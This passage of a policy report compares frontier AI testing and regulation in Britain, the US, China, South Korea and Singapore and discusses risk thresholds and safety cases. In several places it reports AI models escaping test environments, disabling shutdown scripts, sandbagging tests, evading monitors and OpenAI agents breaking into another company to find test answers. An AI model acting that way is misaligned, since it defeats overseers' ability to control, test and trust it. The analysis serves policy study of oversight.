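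Hassabis's proposed regulator would begin with the same limits as CAISI if testing were voluntary at first. FINRA can discipline brokers because they need its membership to do business. The new regulator would gain similar power only when Congress required its tests before a model could be sold, and a company that had welcomed voluntary testing might lobby against that requirement.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

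Britain founded its institute in 2023 and has given it much more money than CAISSI has received. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, put its funding at £80 million a year in a speech on 5 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). At about $1.30 to the pound, that is $104 million, so CAISSI's budget may be closer to a tenth of the institute's than the eighth that the Associated Press reported. Metreweli compared the institute's funding with global spending on AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year. The £80 million is about 0.004% of that.

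The institute has produced some of the clearest public evidence of how quickly models are improving at hacking. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament in September, cites its finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is about 5.3-fold growth per year. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

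At that rate tests soon become too easy. If the institute designed a test with tasks ten times longer than the best current model could manage, models would catch up in about 17 months. By December two OpenAI systems had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The institute therefore has to keep building harder tests to keep measuring the same risk, and it needs early access to new models to judge how hard those tests should be.

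In October 2026 the institute published a list of the practices it thinks developers most need to adopt, but it does not seek to make them compulsory. For now, developers can ignore the list without breaking any law, though a court might one day treat it as evidence of reasonable precautions, much as the judges did with radios on tugboats.

### Reynolds's argument against compulsory tests

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests before release. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". His argument has three premises:

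- Companies build frontier models abroad, mainly in the United States and China.
- If Britain imposed legal duties on those companies, they could withhold their models.
- Britain needs access to the models to understand and reduce the risks.

If all three are true, a testing law could leave Britain less safe than having no law.

MPs who want a law largely accept that geography would limit its reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's legal reach. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, although an American company owns it.

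Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, even if it is developed abroad. Britain already sets such terms for foreign cars and medicines, and the EU's AI Act applies to American developers that offer models in Europe. Foreign development limits Britain's control over training and internal use much more than its control over sales.

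Whether developers would withhold their models from Britain is harder to judge. Britain has about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. Most leading American developers have signed the EU's Code, which shows that they will accept demanding procedures for a large market, but they might not do so for a smaller one.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, including $800 million from Britain, and a testing law delays each of its three yearly releases there by two weeks. Even if the company lost every British sale during those six weeks, the delays would cost it about $92 million, and the real loss would be smaller because many customers would keep paying for the older model. Leaving Britain would cost the full $800 million. A company in this position would probably stay and release its models in Britain a little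 late.

If the British test had to come before release anywhere in the world, however, the company might prefer to give up British customers, because a two-week delay to its global launch could let a rival catch up. A law that covered only sales in Britain would be much less likely to make the company withdraw, although someone could still misuse the model from another country during the delay.

Reynolds's worry also combines two kinds of access. British businesses buy access to released models, mostly through subscriptions and cloud services, while the AI Security Institute gets early access to unreleased ones. Constantin relays a report in The Guardian that officials fear a new regulator could cause the institute to lose its early access to American tools. A company could withdraw that access by ending its voluntary agreement, without losing any British customers.

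A law could prevent that for models the company wanted to sell in Britain by making the institute's access a condition of sale. It would help less with models the company used only internally or released elsewhere. Compelled access might also be worse than voluntary access. A company's engineers now have some reason to explain a strange result to the institute, but under a legal duty its lawyers might supply only what the statute named.

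The American government could also object, which strengthens Reynolds's case. CAISI's duties include resisting foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome, so a British testing law could cause a trade dispute even if developers were willing to comply.

The last premise, that Britain needs access to new models, is the strongest. Without it, the institute could not have measured how quickly models' hacking abilities were growing, and British companies might lack the tools to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. But access only helps Britain understand a danger, and doesn't give it the power to delay a release.

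Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that Reynolds also argued it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. This is true, but few supporters of regulation claim otherwise. A testing law only has to reduce the risks enough to outweigh any lost access. His claim that no single country could pass such a law is too strong if he meant it literally, since California has regulated many of the same companies alone. It is more persuasive if he meant that no country can control the pace of AI alone.

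Even if the argument is right about compulsory tests, it does not apply to every kind of law. A duty to report incidents, or protection for employees who reveal dangers, would not delay a release, so it would give a company much less reason to leave. The government seems open to such laws. In September, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was considering narrower measures against national security risks, and in October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

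### The case made by MPs and the head of MI6

The committee's report, published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first seven correspond closely to the requirements of a benchmark regime:

1. definitions of harms and acceptable risk
2. legal powers to obtain models
3. independent checks of safety claims
4. controls on internal use, training and containment
5. evidence of safety before release
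6. compulsory incident reporting
7. a power to stop

Revision is the only one of the eight requirements without its own heading, though the committee says elsewhere that regulation must become more flexible. The remaining gaps concern irreversible releases, compensation for victims and protection for whistleblowers.

A test can estimate how often a model helps someone make a weapon, but someone must still decide how much of that help to tolerate, and the decision affects everyone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's argument is partly that a government answerable to Parliament should make this decision, which the voluntary system leaves to the developer. Reynolds's fear of losing access does not address that objection, although it may explain why ministers accept the arrangement for now.

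Metreweli made a related case on security grounds. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she wants American and Chinese companies alike to let independent experts test each new model before they release it. She compared this with the checks on aircraft and medicines, and warned that "released models cannot be recalled".

Her warning applies most clearly to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A British law would be hard to apply to these models because a Chinese developer can put the weights online without selling anything in Britain, and British users can download them.

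Metreweli and Reynolds may disagree less than newspapers suggested by contrasting her speech with his interview the next day. She wanted independent testing to become an established requirement for developers worldwide, and he rejected a British statute. The government hopes to reconcile these aims through an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. According to Business Quarter, Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants to keep the option of introducing domestic protections before the negotiations end.

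If that option is credible, it could improve voluntary testing, because developers that know Parliament will act if they withdraw access have a reason to keep providing it. The threat is less credible if ministers publicly say that a law would do more harm than good, as Reynolds did. He may have made it slightly easier for developers to refuse the institute access, which is the outcome he wanted to avoid.

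### Can a voluntary and partly secret scheme be a benchmark?

Some secrecy is necessary. If the tasks in a hacking test are public, a new model may learn the answers during training, and a high score would then reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI's agents went further in July and broke into another company to look for the answers. A realistic test may also include unfixed flaws in real software, or details that would help someone make a weapon. Even the results can be sensitive, because a list of the systems a model can break into would interest a hostile government.

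These reasons justify hiding the test questions and some results, but not everything the American scheme keeps secret. Schools keep an exam paper secret until the day of the exam, but they publish the syllabus beforehand. Similarly, the US government could announce that a covered model is one that can break into a simulated company network of a certain size without human help, while keeping the network's design secret.

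A developer might try to keep its model just below a public threshold. This would be welcome if the model lacked the dangerous ability, but the developer could instead train it to do badly on that kind of test and leave the ability intact. Testers would need some unannounced tasks to catch this, but they could still publish the threshold.

Secrecy is a serious problem for a gold standard meant to serve as a reference, because other countries cannot repeat a test they are not allowed to see. Medical laboratories have a partial solution called proficiency testing. A coordinator sends the same unlabelled samples to many laboratories, compares their answers and reports how closely they agree. CAISI and the British institute could each test the same model without seeing the other's results, then publish the level of agreement without revealing the questions. According to NIST, they have already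 run a joint exercise. Agreement between two close allies might not convince China, but it would give other governments better evidence than one agency's unexplained verdict.

Voluntary participation matters much less for a reference test than for a benchmark regime. Laboratories adopted PCR as their reference for covid because they trusted it, and they did not need a law requiring it. Neither the American nor the British scheme sets a required level of safety, obliges developers to report incidents, or lets officials stop a release, and a developer can avoid the independent check by declining to take part. The American order rules out turning the review into a licence, though a future president could withdraw the order or Congress could override it.

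Other countries are therefore more likely to borrow the testing methods than to adopt either scheme as a whole. CAISSI's draft on measuring uplift is a reasonable candidate because it is public, and anyone can send comments on it until 22 February 2027.

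## Which harms count: China, South Korea and Singapore

European and American rules for frontier models mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. China's compulsory rules mainly cover the content that AI services show the public, including political content. The most basic difference between these regimes is therefore which harms they cover, rather than how strict they are.

Some of the confusion comes from language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so one document can cover a chatbot's errors, stolen data and threats to the state. China's main standard for generative AI uses "security" in its own English title, while CSET's translation mostly uses "safety".

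### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures for generative AI with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt systems that a company only researches or uses internally. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration before launch if a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. An ordinary public chatbot would normally need both.

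The Measures set broad principles, such as upholding "core socialist values" and avoiding discrimination. The numbers come from a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support registration, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval.

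A company launching a chatbot would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Check the training data.** The company samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering the rest, staff check at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. **Write the test questions.** One bank has at least 2,000 questions meant to provoke bad answers. A second has at least 500 that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer.
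3. **Run the tests.** Staff check the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the first bank, and software checks at least 1,000. Both checks must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The company also samples at least 300 questions from each of the other banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.
4. **Register.** The company sends its assessment to the provincial cyberspace office, which can test the service itself before the CAC decides.
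5. **Label the output.** Under rules in force since September 2025, AI-generated content generally needs a visible or audible notice, and files need a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms must look for these labels and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated.
6. **Keep checking.** The company monitors the service, updates its question banks at least monthly and repeats the assessment after important changes to the model.

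These requirements are unusually definite. A sample of 1,000 answers may contain 100 unacceptable ones but not 101. The EU's Code of Practice has no comparable figure. However, companies write their own questions, so one company's test can be much harder than another's.

It is also unclear how closely companies follow the rules. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) raises this doubt because Chinese developers are rushing to release new models. In a September 2026 interview published by China's national radio broadcaster, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admitted that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

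### The 31 risks

The standard lists 31 types of risk, in five groups, that an acceptable answer must avoid. It also sets the minimum number of questions the main bank must contain for each type.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
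| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so a company can distribute the other 870 questions among the risks as it likes.

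Much of this list would be familiar to an EU regulator, except for the political entries. The bank of questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer cannot satisfy the political entries by making its model refuse every question about China. The model has to discuss politics and give answers that officials find acceptable.

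China also has rules about AI companions. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) lists compulsory breaks to prevent addiction, reminders that the companion is not a person, and a ban on intimate virtual relationships for minors. These rules address a harm that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not mention.

The list of 31 risks has no entry for weapons, hacking or loss of control. An assessor could classify bomb-making instructions under terrorism, national security or other prohibited content, but the standard does not require any questions about weapons.

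An earlier document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, came a little closer. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The warning came with no test or pass rate, and it does not appear in the 2025 standard.

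### Official warnings about weapons and loss of control

Chinese officials have nevertheless written much about these dangers, mostly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every September since 2024. The first version warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second added preventing loss of control as a governing principle. The state newspaper China Daily reported that it also warned of losing control over knowledge of "nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this a significant change, although the framework kept the Communist Party's focus on controlling information.

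TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific because by then there were incidents to describe. It reports cases in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI agents could launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task, and that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement. California officials proposed rules on the same subject two months later.

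The framework is not binding. In a state television interview reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as guidance that regulators can use as a ruler to measure companies. This could give it real influence in China, because the CAC also decides whether a service can launch. But the passages on loss of control describe the danger without setting a limit that regulators could measure companies against.

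Several other documents have a similar status or are too general to settle the matter:

- Guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. According to The Straits Times, they also want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.
- TC260's emergency guidelines divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but they are only advice on good practice.
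- The Cybersecurity Law is binding, and its 2025 amendments mention monitoring and assessing AI risks. However, they set no test for a dangerous model.
- Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release. The promise is voluntary.

Political attention to these risks is growing. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for AI to "always remain under human control". The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in September that the regulator had raised concerns about loss of control and the use of AI in biology. It is still hard to tell how urgent officials consider these risks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable.

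Public test results are also scarce. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has a safety benchmark that covers topics such as a model's "appeal for power". But according to the newsletter ChinAI, the benchmark's early 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

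### Does China already have the rules Western executives want?

The Eco-Business opinion article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China already has such rules. Whether this is right depends on which harms the rules are meant to prevent. China's regime meets most of the eight requirements for a benchmark regime if the harm is bad content, but few if it is a catastrophe.

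| Requirement | Harmful or forbidden content | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Public services that could shape opinion | No binding rule for frontier models as such; the Measures exempt internal use |
| Named harms | 31 types | Named in guidance |
| Required level of safety | Pass rates of 90% and 95% | None |
| Evidence | Sampling rules and question banks | Mostly left to the developer |
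| Independent check | Official review before launch | No required test of dangerous abilities |
| Power to stop or delay | Refusing registration or suspending a service | The same powers, but no set level of danger triggers them |
| Incident reporting with penalties | Within hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | Covers many cyberattacks, but not clearly a near miss in a laboratory |
| Revision | Question banks updated monthly | Guidance updated yearly so far |

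There is a good case for the claim. China requires developers to pass an assessment before releasing chatbots to the public, and officials can refuse approval. Neither the AI Act nor any American law in force requires such approval for frontier models. Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would begin with voluntary tests, while China's assessment has been compulsory since 2023. Zhang and colleagues see the numerical thresholds as evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to impose technical limits, and think regulators could extend the system to more severe threats. That would require new tests, but not a new regulator or a new legal duty to seek approval.

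Zhang and colleagues also make much of the case against it. They found that existing rules mainly target content and security problems, and recommended that China require evaluations for catastrophic risk. That recommendation would be unnecessary if the Interim Measures already required them. Hassabis and other Western executives who want testing before release are mainly worried about dangerous abilities, and few of them want a government to assess their models' answers about that government's history. Anthropic has also called for independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed.

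Extending the Chinese system would take more than adding weapons questions to the list. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, because one bad answer does limited damage. Suppose instead that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who asks ten times has a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of getting that help at least once. It is also much harder to mark the answers. An assessor can usually recognise a slur by reading it, but may need a virologist, and perhaps laboratory work, to find out whether instructions for growing a virus would succeed.

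Registration would also miss dangers that arise before launch. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the 31 risk types describes that behaviour. If an unreleased model did the same thing in its developer's own laboratory, the developer would not yet have reached registration.

The claim is therefore right about the kind of rules that China has, and wrong about most of the harms that worry the executives.

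### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers ordinary and frontier risks in separate parts. Most of its detailed duties concern "high-impact" systems, which could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, energy, drinking water, hiring and lending.

Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications. The company responsible must tell applicants about the AI, have a plan for managing its risks, and be able to explain its results as far as is technically feasible. It must also assign people to oversee the system and keep records of its precautions. These requirements are meant to prevent unfair refusals and dangerous mistakes, which a fairly small model could cause.

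The frontier duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as California's, that also meet criteria on how advanced and risky they are. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report on this work to the science ministry. But the Act does not list the risks, so developers can largely choose which to focus on.

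The Act caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. It imposes them for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an official order to correct a violation. A developer that neglected its frontier duties would therefore normally be fined only if it then disobeyed such an order.

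The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This grace period helps small companies that are still working out whether their products count as high-impact. It is harder to justify for the few developers that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, because they already employ people to assess these risks. Until at least late January 2027, those that do little mainly risk an official order and bad publicity.

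### Singapore's voluntary tests

Singapore has no general AI statute and relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for sectors such as finance. The best-known framework is AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022. It combines a checklist of good practice with software that tests conventional AI systems for fairness, robustness and how well people can explain their results. A company might test a hiring model and find that it wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women but only 7% of qualified men. AI Verify would report the gap, but it has no pass mark, so the company would decide whether five percentage points was too much.

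In 2024 Singapore added Project Moonshot, a set of tools for testing language models. The following year it ran a pilot that paired specialist testers with companies using AI. Much of this work concerns everyday failures, such as a customer service chatbot that invents a refund policy or reveals another customer's address.

Singapore deals with more extreme risks mainly through research. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a list of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes methods for assessing loss of control, controlling highly capable systems and building secure places to test them. A companion report covers managing the risks of AI agents. These are plans for learning how to test for such risks, and they do not require developers to run any tests.

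A small country has good reasons to prefer this approach. Singapore has about six million people, so a foreign developer would lose little by leaving, and the government wants AI companies to invest there. Tests are easier to change than statutes. If a test proves misleading, its designers can replace it before a law has forced hundreds of companies to use it. Voluntary tools may also spread abroad more easily, because a laboratory in another country can download and run them without adopting Singapore's laws.

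The main weakness of voluntary rules is that companies with poor products have the least reason to follow them. Singapore seems to recognise this when it considers a harm clear and urgent. In 2024 it passed a law with criminal penalties against digitally faked videos of election candidates during campaigns. Its preference for voluntary rules therefore depends on the harm, and it has not yet decided that frontier risks need a law.

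### Two models, opposite verdicts

Two hypothetical chatbots, Candid and Discreet, are equally capable. Candid will discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown with anyone who asks, but it refuses to help make weapons. Discreet avoids forbidden political subjects, but it gives a patient beginner useful help with a biological weapon. Both behave perfectly in every other respect.

Candid would fail China's test even if its developer included only the minimum number of questions on the three most political risks, which are subversion, harm to the national interest or image, and separatism. The main bank would then have 150 such questions out of 2,000. If Candid answered all of them unacceptably and the rest acceptably, it would score 92.5%, above the 90% pass mark. But the bank of questions it should refuse has at least 60 on these subjects out of 500. Candid would answer them all, so its refusal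 rate would be at most 88%, which is too low to pass.

Discreet would do better. Suppose its developer classes help with weapons as terrorism and writes every terrorism question about weapons. With the minimum number of questions, Discreet gives 50 bad answers out of 2,000 and scores 97.5%. It wrongly answers 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse, so its refusal rate is 96%, just enough to pass. An unlucky sample of 300 questions could still push that rate below 95%, but Discreet would usually pass.

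Chinese officials who learned what Discreet could do would almost certainly stop it. Under the standard, models should refuse "obviously extreme" questions, and China has strict laws on weapons and national security. But the compulsory numerical tests would catch Candid and probably miss Discreet.

| Regime | Candid | Discreet |
|---|---|---|
| China | Fails | Could pass the numerical tests |
| European Union | Passes | Should fail, unless its developer sets a very lax limit |
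| California, New York and Illinois | Legal to release | Legal to release, unless this breaks the developer's own framework |
| US federal government and Britain | No legal barrier | Testers might find the danger, but could not block release |
| South Korea | No political test | Its developer must reduce the risk if the Act's frontier duties apply, but the Act sets no limit |
| Singapore | No compulsory test | No compulsory test |

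Western governments also take an interest in the political content of models' answers. When America's testing centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it counted how often they repeated misleading narratives from the Chinese Communist Party. Candid would score well on that measure and Discreet might score badly, for reasons unrelated to weapons.

Refusing more requests does not always make a model safer, because safeguards that block attackers can also block the people responding to an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

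A country that counts more kinds of AI output as safety failures does not necessarily protect people better. Instructions for a biological weapon endanger people under any government, while an accurate account of the Tiananmen crackdown mainly threatens a government's control over what its citizens know. A defender of China's approach could argue that every country decides which speech is harmful. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, and the EU's Code of Practice treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. This argument has some merit, but it does not remove the difference between endangering people and threatening a government's control over information.

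Chinese guidance and Western rules both name biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so governments seeking a common standard could try to agree on tests for those dangers and leave political content to each country. Negotiators would still have to separate the shared dangers from older disputes, because Framework 3.0 also classes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as an AI safety risk, a definition the United States is unlikely to accept.

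## Whether "safe enough" can be measured

Even if governments agreed on which dangers to test for, they would still have to decide which results count as a pass. For the most severe harms, the European Union, South Korea and the three American states with frontier laws leave that decision largely to developers. A government that wanted to decide for itself would have to choose a limit on risk and find a way to check whether a model stays within it.

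### Probability and severity

An acceptable-risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm above which nobody may develop or use a system. Both probability and severity matter. A yearly 1-in-100 chance of an accident that kills ten people and a yearly 1-in-a-million chance of one that kills 100,000 both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year, but most people would treat them very differently, because a country can recover and learn from the first accident, while the second would be one of the worst disasters in its history.

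Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial sites, published a threshold of this kind in 2001. It considers the risk from a single major site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. An AI law could copy this format, and the figure of 50 deaths is close to the one in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The law would also have to specify whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. If ten developers each ran a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, the yearly chance of a disaster somewhere would be about 1 in 500. If the limit applied to each model and every developer had five models in use, the chance would be about 1 in 100.

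*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, gives two reasons for stating the accepted level of risk openly. First, a developer that states no limit still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot easily challenge an unwritten limit. Second, a written limit makes it obvious when standards slip. If a company moved its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, anyone could see that it now accepted ten times the risk, whereas nobody could be sure what had changed if it replaced "severe" with "unacceptable".

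### Capability limits and comparisons with rivals

Many developers use a capability limit instead of a stated risk. The limit describes something a model must not be able to do, at least without extra safeguards. It is easier to test because testers can watch a model attempt a task, whereas the probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to commit one and what materials they can get.

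Stelling and colleagues explain how a capability limit should connect to risk. The developer picks one measurement of danger, such as how much a model helps beginners with a weapon, and another of protection, such as the share of dangerous requests its filters stop. If the first reaches a set value, the second must reach a matching one. If it cannot, the developer should pause.

The weakness is in choosing the matching values. If 1,000 people a year seek help with a weapon, 1% of them would succeed with an unfiltered model, and the filters stop 99% of those who would, then the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. If 10,000 people try, it is one a year, even though both measurements of the model are the same. Testing the model can't show how many attackers there will be, so somebody has to estimate that number.

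It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a limit. Anthropic has two limits for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel ones. The company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower limit but not the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Another team of honest assessors might have judged that the model had reached the higher limit.

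Some developers also compare their models with their rivals'. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon mention this comparison. The reasoning makes sense for a single company, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's.

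Comparing a release with models already available works badly as a common standard, because the limit rises each time a riskier model is released. Suppose every developer considers a release acceptable if it is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. Eight releases in a row at that limit would more than double the risk, and each developer could truthfully claim to have added very little.

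### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. Britain has required them from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to argue that its platform is safe enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

For frontier models, Stelling and colleagues list three usual kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it even if the model could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. A safety case for an AI agent that writes a company's software might combine the last two, presenting tests in which the agent rarely misbehaved and evidence that a monitor caught it when it did.

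A safety case suits AI better than a fixed checklist in some ways, because the argument can follow each system's design. But someone still has to define "acceptable" risk, because two equally sound safety cases could use very different limits.

A safety case can also be thorough and wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the crash, was full of errors, and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

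AI developers have no such long record to mislead them, but their evidence goes out of date much faster. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In one test, the institute asked models to escape from a simulated closed environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed from the weakest of these environments in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

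Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so these figures do not describe the product customers use. Still, a safety case that relied on the earlier figure would have needed rewriting for the new model.

### What developers' frameworks commit them to

Developers' safety frameworks have similar headings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists shared features such as when to run evaluations and how to update the policy. Stelling and colleagues examined how much the frameworks promise under those headings. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies that published these frameworks had agreed to write them at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

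The scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion. So most companies could improve a good deal by copying their rivals, but even a framework made of the best existing parts would fall far short of the benchmark.

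The commonest gaps were in four areas:

- **Unknown risks.** No company committed itself to a process for finding kinds of danger that were not already on its list.
- **Risk tolerance.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. None published probability or severity scores for the harms it had modelled.
- **Loss of control.** Companies mostly described research they hoped to do, where the criteria asked for safeguards.
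- **Independent oversight.** Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

These percentages rate documents, so a careless company could score well by promising a lot, while a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The researchers also checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a company could earn credit for a capability limit that was far too high. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company among the 12, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and includes the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

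The choice of criteria also affects how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its 34% applies to the previous version. The closest thing to a later update is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but it covers much more than frameworks and uses different criteria, so comparing the two can't show whether frameworks improved in between. None of the nine companies in the index did better than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic again came first, with 2.66, and OpenAI second, with 2.28. eWeek also notes that the grades do not certify how safely any particular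 model performs.

### How many trials a numerical limit needs

Suppose a regulator did set a numerical limit on failures. The most direct check would be to run the model many times and count them. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

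(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Failures this rate would allow at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
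| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 every ten days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

The third column gives the highest number of daily failures that the test cannot rule out. A model that passed 300,000 trials might never fail, or it might fail as often as ten times a day. Ten bad recipes a day might be tolerable, but ten answers that give usable help with a biological weapon would not be.

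After a single failure, the tester would need about 474,000 trials, instead of 300,000, to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If the developer fixes the fault, the model has changed, so strictly speaking the tester should restart the count.

The amount of work a test takes depends mainly on how hard the results are to judge. Software can check in a moment whether an agent deleted the wrong file. If a virologist had to spend half an hour on each answer, judging 300,000 answers would take 150,000 hours, or roughly 80 years of full-time work.

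### Where the calculation breaks down

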